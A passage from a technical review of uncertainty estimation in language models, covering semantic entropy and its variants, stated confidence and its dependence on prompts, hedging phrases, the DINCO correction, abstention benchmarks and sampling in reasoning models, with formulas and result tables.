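Sorting answers into groups requires a yes-or-no decision on every pair. Suppose ten samples are long sentences that agree on most points but differ in small details. Each may end up in its own group, and discrete semantic entropy is then 2.30, the same as for ten unrelated answers. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, found a rank correlation of 0.83 between the length of Llama-3.1-8B's answers and the number of groups.

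Their alternative skips the grouping and works directly with the similarity $f$ of every pair of answers:

$$\mathrm{SNNE}(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\!\left(\frac{f(a_i,a_j)}{\tau}\right)$$

The inner sum is large when answer $a_i$ has close neighbours among the samples, which lowers the uncertainty. The constant $\tau$ controls how much the closest neighbours dominate the sum. Discrete semantic entropy is a special case in which all pairs within a group have the same similarity and pairs from different groups contribute nothing.

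On five question-answering datasets, the mean AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.83 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.80 to 0.84 for Phi-3-mini. It rose only from 0.79 to 0.80 for the older Llama2-7B, whose answers averaged about half as many words. The gain was much larger on summaries. When Phi-3-mini's summaries were graded with BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, PRR rose from 0.37 for discrete semantic entropy to 0.64.

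Oddly, the similarity measure that worked best overall in these tests was ROUGE-L, which scores shared sequences of words. The method was designed to improve on semantic entropy, yet it worked best when it compared wording, though by degree instead of by exact match. Word overlap may be a reasonable guide to meaning in long answers, because two long answers with no words in common are rarely paraphrases.

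### The cost of repeated sampling

OATML estimates that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computation as a plain answer. Much of that computation produces duplicate answers. For example, once six samples have given the answer "Appalachia", a seventh adds little information.

Park and Cho (2025), in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, discourage duplicates while the model is still writing. At each step, their sampler lowers the score of any token that would bring the unfinished answer closer in meaning to an earlier one:

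$$\log \tilde q(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \lambda \max_{s \in S} E(y_{\le t}, s)$$

Here $S$ is the set of earlier answers, $E$ is the average probability of entailment in the two directions, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary entailment models are meant for complete sentences, so Park and Cho retrained a small part of one to handle unfinished sentences.

Steering makes rare meanings look more common than they are. To correct for this, the method weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. An answer that steering made three times as likely gets a weight of one third before rescaling.

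With 16 samples per question from LLaMA 3 8B-Instruct, steering raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.79 to 0.84 on TriviaQA and from 0.68 to 0.77 on CoQA. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it rose only from 0.88 to 0.89. These comparisons hold the number of samples fixed, so they show better estimates from 16 answers but don't directly measure how much money a system could save. Steering must also generate answers one at a time, whereas ordinary sampling can generate them in parallel.

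*Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates uncertainty from a single answer, which takes less compute than sampling several. The method groups the vocabulary's tokens by meaning in advance. As the model writes, the method adds up the probability of all the tokens related to the one the model chose. This removes some of the doubt about wording without a second model.

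### One wrong answer, repeated

If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, all ten answers fall into one group and semantic entropy is 0. No correction for wording or sample size fixes this. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined questions for which all sampled answers had the same meaning. For Qwen3-8B, about 44% of these unanimous answers were wrong on a set of short factual questions in Chinese, and about 25% were wrong on TriviaQA.

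Their remedy goes back to the logits, because turning these raw scores into probabilities discards their overall level. Two tokens with logits of 2 and 1 get probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and so do two tokens with logits of 12 and 11. Earlier research had found that logits tend to be higher on material resembling the training data, so the level may show whether the model knows the subject. Semantic energy averages the logits $z$ of the tokens in each answer, adds up these averages within a group, and reverses the sign:

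$$U(c) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in c} \frac{1}{T_i} \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} z_t^{(i)}$$

$T_i$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, and a higher $U$ means more doubt. When all the sampled answers to a question have the same meaning, semantic entropy is 0, so its AUROC on such questions is 0.5. Semantic energy had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67 on these questions, across two models and two datasets. Over all questions, its AUROC was 3 to 6 points higher than that of semantic entropy.

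An AUROC of 0.67 means that the method still ranks a third of the pairs in the wrong order. Ma and colleagues also concede that training does not fix the scale of the logits, and that the logits carry this information only as a side effect of how developers initialise and regularise their models.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated repeated errors from scattered ones. They called an error self-consistent if the greedy answer and 15 sampled answers were all wrong and all meant the same thing. For each model and dataset, they built two test sets. Both sets had the same number of wrong answers and the same number of right answers. The ranges below cover four models on trivia and science questions.

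| Method | AUROC, repeated errors | AUROC, scattered errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probabilities | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Self-verification | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Classifier on the model's internal states | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| The same, plus a second model's internal states | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

The result in the first row follows partly from how Tan and colleagues defined repeated errors. They selected errors whose samples agreed, so semantic entropy had almost no chance of flagging them. Its score can even fall below 0.5, because some of the right answers vary. The other rows are more informative because all of those methods did worse even though the selection didn't force them to.

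The method in the last row relies on different models tending to repeat different mistakes. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. A second model is therefore given the first model's answer, and a small classifier is trained on the second model's internal states to predict whether the answer is right. This requires labelled examples and access to the second model's internals, so it lacks the main convenience of semantic entropy.

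Tan and colleagues also found that scattered errors became much rarer as models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, while repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly. If that continues in larger models, semantic entropy will detect a shrinking share of errors.

### The clustering critique

Clustering sorts items into groups by similarity, without labels for the correct groups. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* that the main uncertainty methods do only this, and so measure whether a model is consistent with itself, not whether it is right. In an example from their conference slides, a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia three times out of three. This agreement makes the answer look reliable, although the capital is Canberra.

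This description is plainly correct for semantic entropy, which includes a clustering step. The argument is weaker for self-verification, which involves only one answer at a time. Chen, Da and colleagues point out that a model's internal states separate into two regions, one for answers the model rated as probably true and one for the rest. But a perfect detector of true statements would presumably separate them too, so the pattern doesn't show that the score is unrelated to the truth.

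They also show how little the methods agree. On a set of science questions, they listed the 10% that each method rated most uncertain, then divided the number of questions on both lists by the number on either. The result for semantic entropy and self-verification was 0.08, compared with about 0.05 for two random lists. Such low overlap is a serious problem for anyone choosing a method, and it casts doubt on the claim that the methods all measure the same thing.

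One possible defence is that an uncertainty score should measure the model's confidence in its answer, so a model that consistently answers "Sydney" should score as certain even if that answer is wrong. Chen, Da and colleagues reply that such a score is useless as a safeguard, and that researchers already grade their methods against correct answers. Their objection seems right for any system that has to decide whether to show an answer to a user.

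The better defence of semantic entropy is that low agreement still predicts errors when the model lacks the fact. A model that has never learned the opening year of a railway station spreads its probability over many plausible years, so its samples scatter. Semantic entropy detects these scattered errors with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. Farquhar and colleagues never claimed that it would catch errors that don't scatter, and McCabe and colleagues describe semantic entropy scores as indicators of diversity in meaning.

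Chen, Da and colleagues answer that a high AUROC comes mostly from easy cases and hides the dangerous ones. Simple arithmetic bears them out. AUROC is an average over pairs of right and wrong answers, so the overall figure is a weighted average of the figures for each kind of error. Take 0.45 for repeated errors and 0.88 for scattered ones, both within the ranges that Tan and colleagues found:

| Share of errors that are repeated | Overall AUROC |
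|---|---|
| 10% | 0.84 |
| 25% | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.67 |

A method can therefore reach 0.77, close to the *Nature* result, while missing a quarter of all errors entirely. Chen, Da and colleagues would measure how many errors a method catches while raising false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of right answers. Semantic entropy would probably do poorly by that standard, but it could still be useful for deciding when to look something up, where a false alarm only leads to an unnecessary search. High entropy is a reason to check an answer, at least when the question has only one right answer, but zero entropy is weak evidence that the answer is true.

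## Asking the model how sure it is: stated confidence and its dependence on the question

When a model repeats the same wrong answer, no measure of spread can flag the error. Asking the model how sure it is doesn't require its samples to differ. This method needs only one answer and a few extra tokens, works with services that return only text, and produces a number users can read. But that number depends heavily on how the developer asks for it, and sometimes very little on the answer.

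### Four ways to ask

The simplest prompt requests the answer and the confidence together. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, used one that Tian and colleagues wrote in 2023. In paraphrase:

> Answer the question below with one short guess, and give the chance, from 0.0 to 1.0, that your guess is right. Don't explain. Put the guess after "Guess:" and the chance after "Probability:".

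A developer can also ask about confidence in a second query, after the model answers. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) did this in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* with two wordings, one asking for a decimal between 0 and 1 and the other for a percentage. Self-verification also uses a second query.

The prompt can also request several guesses with a probability for each, so that the model has to consider alternatives. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked for two guesses and kept only the one with the higher confidence. With the open model Qwen3-32B, this raised the mean AUROC on four classification datasets from 0.661 to 0.689. Finally, the model can state its confidence in phrases such as "very likely".

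The replies below are invented, for the question about the new Fallout game.

| Way of asking | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| Number with the answer | "Guess: Appalachia. Probability: 0.9" |
| Second query after "Appalachia" | "90%" |
| Several guesses | "Appalachia 0.7, Boston 0.2" |
| Phrase | "It is very likely Appalachia" |

None of these replies lets the user see whether the remaining doubt concerns the release dates or the meaning of "new".

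### The same answers, measured in three contexts

Researchers disagree about whether stated confidence is better than the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Kim and Kang cite one study that found stated confidence better calibrated and another that found token probabilities better on less common questions. They tested whether such findings could depend on the measurement alone.

Their token score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's $L$ tokens, which keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long:

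$$c_{\text{token}} = \left(\prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, \text{context})\right)^{1/L}$$

The context is the text before the answer. If a model wrote "Appalachia" in reply to one prompt, a researcher can place the same word after any other text and read the probability the model assigns to it there.

Kim and Kang tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B. They took questions from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA, the science dataset SciQ and four subjects of MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Each of the 20 model-dataset pairs had 734 to 1,155 questions. Each model answered each question once, by greedy decoding, under the prompt paraphrased above. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, stated confidence and correctness label fixed and measured the answer's token score in three contexts.

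| Score for the same answers | Mean ECE | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token score after the bare question and "Answer:" | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token score with "Answer:" moved to the start of the model's reply | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token score under the prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence has an AUROC 0.134 higher than the token score's after a bare question, but 0.055 lower under the original prompt. The answers are the same in both comparisons.

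Averages over the 20 combinations understate the change, because gains in some cancel losses in others. Ignoring signs, the gap in AUROC between the two scores averaged 0.145 after a bare question, and switching to the original prompt changed it by an average of 0.189. For ECE, the gap averaged 0.304 and changed by 0.287. Under each metric, the switch reversed which score was better in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only reversals that the 95% intervals supported. The shift was at least as large in four bigger models, the largest with 72 billion parameters.

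The mean token score rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 under the original prompt, but its mean ECE barely changed, from 0.309 to 0.308. The scores after a bare question understated accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations, and those under the original prompt overstated it in all 20. Models that were usually right therefore tended to look better calibrated under the original prompt, and models that were usually wrong tended to look worse.

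Most of the change came from the instruction to give only a short guess, which raised the token score's AUROC from 0.549 with the plain question to 0.722. Asking for a probability hardly affected the ranking. The instruction probably helped because a model given only the question may begin with a full sentence, so a two-word answer gets a low probability whether or not it is true.

The comparison between token probabilities and stated confidence is unstable mainly when researchers read token probabilities under a prompt that doesn't specify the form of the answer. When Kim and Kang started from the short-guess prompt instead of the bare question, the AUROC gap moved by only 0.050, and none of the supported reversals remained. In a multiple-choice format, the ranking of the two scores by AUROC never changed either. If a system scores its own answers, it makes sense to use the prompt that produced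 them, and under that prompt the token score ranked answers better on average than stated confidence did.

### Confidence that barely depends on the answer

Kim and Kang also replaced the model's guess with other answers and had the model write only the probability. An answer borrowed from an unrelated question received an average probability of 0.183, so the models gave absurd answers low probabilities. But a correct answer received only 0.056 more than another model's wrong answer to the same question.

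Wording had a larger effect. On TriviaQA, the models gave 0.114 more confidence to the dataset's preferred form of a correct answer than to an equally correct alternative name. When Kim and Kang supplied the alternative name, the models were even slightly less confident in the correct answer than in the plausible wrong one. The models seem to have been more confident in familiar wording, since the preferred form matched their own correct answers in 77% of cases and the alternative in only 18%.

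Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, found a similar weakness with 11 models. They drew ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. Their sensitivity measure compares how much confidence differs between two groups with how much it differs within the largest group. A value near 0 means that changing an answer's meaning affects the confidence no more than changing its wording.

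| Method | Sensitivity, SciQ | Sensitivity, PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Self-verification | 0.18 | 0.25 |

Otherwise, stated confidence hardly changed across ten small variations of the prompt, or across differently worded answers with the same meaning. This is consistent with the TriviaQA result, because Xia and colleagues compared wordings the models had produced themselves, whereas Kim and Kang supplied names the models seldom used.

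A confidence score can do well on the usual tests even if it ignores the answer. Xia and colleagues simulated a scorer based only on each question's difficulty. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.01, because answers to easy questions are usually right. Such a score can help a system decide which questions to pass to a person, but it can't help the system choose between "Appalachia" and "Boston" as answers to one question, since both would get the same score.

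### Overstatement on hard questions

Karmakar and Chatterjee compared stated confidence with token probabilities on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam with up to ten options per question. Their main results cover five open models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters.

| Model | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, token probability | Difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.707 | 0.125 | 0.582 | 27.5% |
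| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.625 | 0.085 | 0.540 | 22.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.608 | 0.192 | 0.416 | 29.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.673 | 0.315 | 0.358 | 25.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.783 | 0.497 | 0.286 | 15.7% |

Karmakar and Chatterjee found that mean stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. Mistral-7B, for example, answered about 27% of the questions correctly but stated an average confidence of roughly 98%. The overstatement persisted when they asked for a percentage instead of a decimal.

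On four easier benchmarks, the difference between the two errors was mostly near zero or negative. Uniformly high confidence is nearly accurate when most answers are correct, so easy tests can hide the problem. The size of the difference also depends on how token confidence is defined. Karmakar and Chatterjee rescaled the probabilities of the valid option letters to add up to 1, and found that this choice alone changed a model's ECE by 0.149 on average. That is about half the smallest difference in the table, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

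Some replies contained no confidence number that a program could read. With one wording of the task, Mistral-7B gave a readable number in only 0.2% of its replies on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences to classify as positive or negative. Karmakar and Chatterjee excluded conditions in which fewer than 80% of the replies were readable. Dropping the unreadable replies without reporting it would mean measuring calibration only on the questions that happened to produce a number.

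Larger models than these have had similar problems. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, asked models for lists of guesses, each with a probability, on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The ECE was 0.338 for GPT-4.1 and 0.535 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, two commercial models from 2025.

### Too few numbers to choose from

Models round their stated confidence, as people usually do when they say they are "90% sure". Merdjanovska and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B used only eight confidence values across all of SST-2: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98%. It stated exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also favoured a few values.

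When a model rounds its stated confidence, developers have few thresholds for rejecting answers. On SST-2, rejecting the least confident 23.6% of Qwen3-32B's answers left 97.9% accuracy on the rest. A developer who needed 98% would have to use the next available threshold, which rejected 39.7%.

It also distorts evaluation. A common comparison uses the area under the curve behind PRR, which plots accuracy against the share of rejected answers. With only a few thresholds, the curve has few real points, so the researcher must decide how to fill the gaps. Linear interpolation joins the points with straight lines, while stepwise interpolation keeps the accuracy constant until the next threshold.

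Suppose four samples all agree on 90% of the questions, and the shared answer is right 70% of the time. The system can reject its answers to the other 10%, but it can't rank the unanimous ones. By convention, the accuracy-rejection curve ends at an accuracy of 1 when the system rejects everything. A straight line from 0.70 to 1 gives an average accuracy of 0.85 between 10% and 100% rejection, even though no threshold on the score falls within that range. Stepwise interpolation gives 0.70.

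| Score, Qwen3-32B | Area, linear | Area, stepwise |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 | 0.683 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 |
| Two guesses with probabilities | 0.757 | 0.731 |
| Mean stated confidence over four samples | 0.741 | 0.734 |
| Token probability | 0.723 | 0.723 |

Agreement falls from first place to last. Merdjanovska and colleagues are right to prefer the stepwise figures, because a developer can't use a threshold that doesn't exist. However, agreement's low score is partly due to using four samples, since more would allow more distinct values.

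Their remedy makes use of the probabilities behind the digits. When a model writes "95", it has also given some probability to other digits in each position. The method replaces each digit with its average value:

$$\text{confidence} = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(\text{tens}=d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(\text{units}=d)$$

If the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, the confidence is 87 + 4 = 91. The formula treats the two digits as independent, which is only approximately true.

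On SST-2, the number of distinct confidence values rose from 8 to 630, and the system could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of its answers. Averaged over the four datasets, the stepwise area rose from 0.713 to 0.736 with no extra computation. The ECE barely changed, from 0.235 to 0.234, so the finer confidence values did not correct the miscalibration. The method also needs access to token probabilities.

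### What "very likely" means

Phrases avoid false precision, but a reader has to know how much confidence each one expresses. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected human ratings of 115 phrases from earlier psychological studies, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. They then prompted models to use such phrases in their answers and fitted a number to each phrase to best predict which answers were right. The table compares the two sets of numbers for GPT-4o on SciQ.

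| Phrase | Human rating | Value fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| "absolutely certain" | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| "almost certain" | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| "I think" | 0.630 | 0.710 |
| "very likely" | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| "likely" | 0.655 | 0.000 |

A reader who takes GPT-4o's "very likely" to mean what a person would mean by it would trust the answer far too much. The individual values are probably rough, though, because a fitted value of 0 for "likely" is hard to take literally and two other phrases have exactly the same value as "very likely".

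The fitted values also don't show what the model means by a phrase. If GPT-4o's "very likely" answers are often wrong, the model may be using the phrase differently from people, or it may mean the same thing and be overconfident. The human ratings worked poorly in some cases. With GPT-4o on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they gave an AUROC of 0.41, worse than guessing. The fitted values raised it to around 0.6.

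Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, separated the two explanations by leaving correctness out. They asked whether a model uses each phrase consistently by its own standard. A model could use "perhaps" for claims it almost always repeats when asked again, and a reader who knew this could still interpret the word. For every sentence containing a phrase, they drew further answers from the model and measured the share that didn't contradict the sentence. They averaged these shares to get the phrase's value for that model and dataset.

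Across 13 models and 11 datasets, the value of a phrase varied between tasks. For GPT-5, a phrase's value differed from the measured confidence by an average of 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on questions from a different one. Gemini 3.1 Pro was steadier, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12, but its phrases all had similar values, so its choice of phrase conveyed little about its confidence.

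Most models kept their phrases in roughly the same order from one dataset to another, but much of that order came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan removed the unhedged sentences. A reader can therefore learn something from whether a model hedges, but much less from which hedge it uses.

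### DINCO: rating the rivals as well

Wang and Stengel-Eskin suggest that models overstate their confidence partly because of suggestibility, meaning that presenting a claim to a model makes it more likely to accept the claim. If a model has no information about a person called Kang Ji-hwan, it may give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. He can't have been born in both years, so the ratings should total at most 100%. The total of 120% shows that they are inflated, even though neither looks unreasonable alone.

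They first checked whether this happens more often when a model is wrong. Qwen3-8B rated ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 TriviaQA questions. Its total confidence across the ten answers had a higher mean and median on questions it got wrong, which fits the explanation. The totals also often exceeded 1 on questions it got right, possibly because some of those answers were lucky guesses.

Their method, DINCO (Distractor-Normalized Coherence), corrects for the inflation by dividing a rating by the total. It starts with the model's answer and its confidence in that answer, then gets rival answers from the model. If token probabilities are available, it finds the rivals with beam search, which follows several of the most probable continuations at once. Otherwise, it asks the model to list them.

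The model rates each rival in a separate query. If all the candidates appeared in one prompt, the model could adjust its ratings to add up to 100%, which would hide the inflation the method is meant to measure.

Some rivals repeat one another, and some are compatible with the original answer. A small entailment model, like the one used for semantic entropy, supplies two weights for each rival $c$:

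$$w_{\text{unique}}(c) = \frac{1}{\sum_{c'} P(c' \text{ entails } c)}, \qquad w_{\text{contra}}(c) = \frac{P(c_0 \text{ contradicts } c) + P(c \text{ contradicts } c_0)}{2}$$

Here $c_0$ is the original answer, and the sum runs over all the rivals, including $c$ itself. Two rivals with the same meaning get a uniqueness weight of one half each, so together they count once. A rival that doesn't contradict the original answer gets a contradiction weight near 0. With $f$ for the model's ratings, the normalized confidence is

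$$f_{\text{norm}}(c_0) = \frac{f(c_0)}{\max\!\left(1,\; f(c_0) + \sum_c f(c)\,w_{\text{unique}}(c)\,w_{\text{contra}}(c)\right)}$$

Taking the maximum with 1 prevents the method from raising a rating. If the model rejects every rival, the total may be below 1, in which case its original confidence does not change.

The following invented ratings extend the birth-year example.

| Claim | Rating | Uniqueness | Contradiction | Contribution to total |
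|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in 1980 (the answer) | 0.6 | | | 0.6 |
| Born in 1990 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 |
| The birth year was 1990 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Born in 1985 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |

The total is 1.5, and dividing by it lowers the confidence in 1980 from 0.6 to 0.4. DINCO then averages this figure with the share of samples that give the same answer. If one of five samples is 1980, the result is (0.4 + 0.2)/2 = 0.3.

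The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA. The ratings in this test were self-verification probabilities, not stated percentages.

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original rating | 0.240 | 0.817 |
| Agreement, ten samples | 0.236 | 0.785 |
| Normalized rating | 0.171 | 0.853 |
| DINCO | 0.097 | 0.879 |

DINCO used five rival answers and five samples, which Wang and Stengel-Eskin count as ten calls. They report that it outperformed measuring agreement over 100 samples, since using more than ten samples hardly improved that measure. DINCO's ten calls took 32% more computation than ten plain samples because the model also had to rate the rivals. The 100 samples took 7.6 times as much computation as DINCO.

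That comparison involved one model and one dataset, and the advantage is smaller elsewhere. For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, DINCO had a much lower ECE than the plain probability of the answer (0.089 against 0.263) but a slightly lower AUROC (0.786 against 0.800). A text-only version that uses stated percentages had an ECE of 0.161 and an AUROC of only 0.605, compared with 0.750 for agreement. With only text available, DINCO therefore made the numbers more realistic on average, but agreement was better at identifying wrong answers.

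The correction also assumes that only one of the conflicting claims can be true, which may be false when the question is ambiguous. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to Appalachia and 0.9 to Boston as the setting of "the new Fallout game", because each is right under one reading of "new". An entailment model would probably classify the two claims as contradictory, so the normalized confidence in each would fall to 0.5. It would also be 0.5 for a model that hadn't learned either release date and accepted both suggestions. The contradiction weight should do better on the desert animals, because "a camel lives in the desert" doesn't contradict the same statement about a fennec fox.

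### Declining to answer

A model that replies "I don't know" has also reported its confidence, with two possible values instead of a hundred. It has indicated that its confidence is too low to justify an answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering, measures how often models fail to do this. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model didn't answer correctly:

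$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partial} + \text{declined}}$$

Rates vary widely among the leading models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium reasoning effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest on the current board, at 4%. The same firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, and its October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort.

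A low rate doesn't mean that a model answers more questions correctly. A model that declined every question would score 0%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate at 8%. Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes a net score, which adds points for right answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and ignores refusals. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, with an accuracy of 79%. These figures imply that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, which means it gave a wrong answer instead of declining on roughly 57% of the questions it didn't get right.

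Under the net score, a model should answer whenever its probability $p$ of being right is above 0.5, because answering earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ on average and declining earns 0. A medical service would want a much higher threshold. A high guessing rate can mean that a model doesn't detect when it is likely to be wrong, or that it does and answers anyway. The October article reported 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and the current board shows 4% at medium effort, so the setting for how long the model reasons may also change how readily it answers.

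## Self-report and agreement compared in reasoning models

Many of the models discussed so far answer immediately, but a reasoning model first writes a long chain of thought in which it can try an approach, check it and abandon it. If asked where the new Fallout game is set, it might start with Boston, recall a later release and end with Appalachia. A single sample may therefore already contain some of the doubt that an ordinary model would show only across ten samples. If so, stated confidence should become more informative and extra samples less useful. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) measured how much stated confidence and agreement between samples each improve with more samples, and how much combining them helps.

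### Doubt inside one sample

There is good evidence that long reasoning makes stated confidence better calibrated. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same bases, all with about 32 billion parameters. The reasoning models did better on every calibration metric in 33 of 36 comparisons. Higher accuracy alone doesn't explain the improvement, since on TriviaQA R1-Distill-Qwen was about as accurate as its ordinary counterpart (72.7% against 71.8%) but had an ECE of 0.042 instead of 0.129.

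To find out which part of the reasoning mattered, they removed parts of this model's chains and asked for its answer and confidence again.

| Chain of thought, TriviaQA | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the passage assessing its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without abandoned alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the abandoned alternatives did far more damage than removing the explicit self-assessment. Podolak and Verma (2025) offer an explanation in *Read Your Own Mind*. They gave a second model only the chain of thought from DeepSeek R1-32B, and it arrived at very similar confidences. Stated confidence may therefore be little more than a summary of the alternatives considered in the reasoning. If so, it also measures spread, but within one sample instead of across several, and a second sample might add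 little.

### Three scores from the same samples

Suppose a system draws $K$ samples with answers $a_i$ and stated confidences $c_i$ between 0 and 1. Let $\hat a$ be the most common answer, with ties broken at random. Agreement is the share of samples that give it:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[a_i=\hat a]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The second score averages stated confidence over the $m$ samples that gave the most common answer:

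$$\text{stated} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\,:\,a_i=\hat a} c_i$$

The third is a weighted sum of the two, with equal weights by default:

$$\text{mix} = \lambda\cdot\text{agreement} + (1-\lambda)\cdot\text{stated}, \qquad \lambda = 0.5$$

In the Fallout example, six of the ten samples mean Appalachia once the answers are grouped by meaning, so agreement is 0.6. If the average stated confidence of those six is 0.9, the mix is (0.6 + 0.9)/2 = 0.75. The confidences of the other four samples don't count, so the mix would still be 0.75 if all three Boston samples had a stated confidence of 0.99.

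With only two samples, agreement is either 1 or 0.5. Two Appalachia answers at 0.9 give a mix of 0.95, and one Appalachia and one Boston, both at 0.9, give 0.70. The disagreement lowers the mix by 0.25, as much as a drop of 50 percentage points in stated confidence would. Models seldom state confidence that low. Yoon and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Qwen rarely stated less than 55%. In practice, then, the mix ranks nearly all questions with two matching answers above those with two different ones, and stated confidence determines the order within each group.

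This may help explain why Del and colleagues got almost the same AUROC for any weighting that kept both signals. For example, with two samples and stated confidences between 0.8 and 1, every $\lambda$ from about 0.29 up to just below 1 produces the same ranking.

### Results on 17 tasks

Del and colleagues tested three open reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The 17 tasks covered mathematics, other sciences (including economics and engineering) and a group labelled humanities, which included law and business. Each model answered every question ten times. To estimate the AUROC for two, five and eight samples, they picked that many of the ten answers at random for each question, computed the scores, and averaged the result over many draws.

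| Field | Stated, 1 sample | Stated, 8 | Agreement, 2 | Agreement, 8 | Mix, 2 | Mix, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Other sciences | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.666 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.633 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

In all three fields, combining stated confidence with agreement between answers gave a higher average AUROC with two samples than either signal alone gave with eight. Most of the benefit came from checking whether the two answers matched. In the other sciences, averaging two stated confidences instead of using one added 0.020, while the combination added 0.064. Going from two samples to five raised the combination's AUROC by 0.013, and going from five to eight raised it by 0.005. Each sample from a reasoning model can run to tens of thousands of tokens, so stopping at two is a sensible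 default.

The mathematics figures need more caution. One of the three tasks, the American school competition AIME, had only 60 problems but counts as much in the average as the 1,351 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro. With eight samples, gpt-oss-20b's most common answer was right on 98.2% of the AIME problems, which leaves about one error for the scores to detect. Without AIME, the mix with two samples averages 0.816, almost the same as stated confidence with eight (0.812). Its gain over a single stated confidence falls from 0.129 to 0.079, not much above the 0.064 in the other fields. Del and colleagues suggest that mathematics benefits most because developers train reasoning models most heavily on it. That may be true, but much of the evidence comes from the 60 AIME problems.

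They also write that agreement never overtakes stated confidence within eight samples. This is true of the field averages but not of every task.

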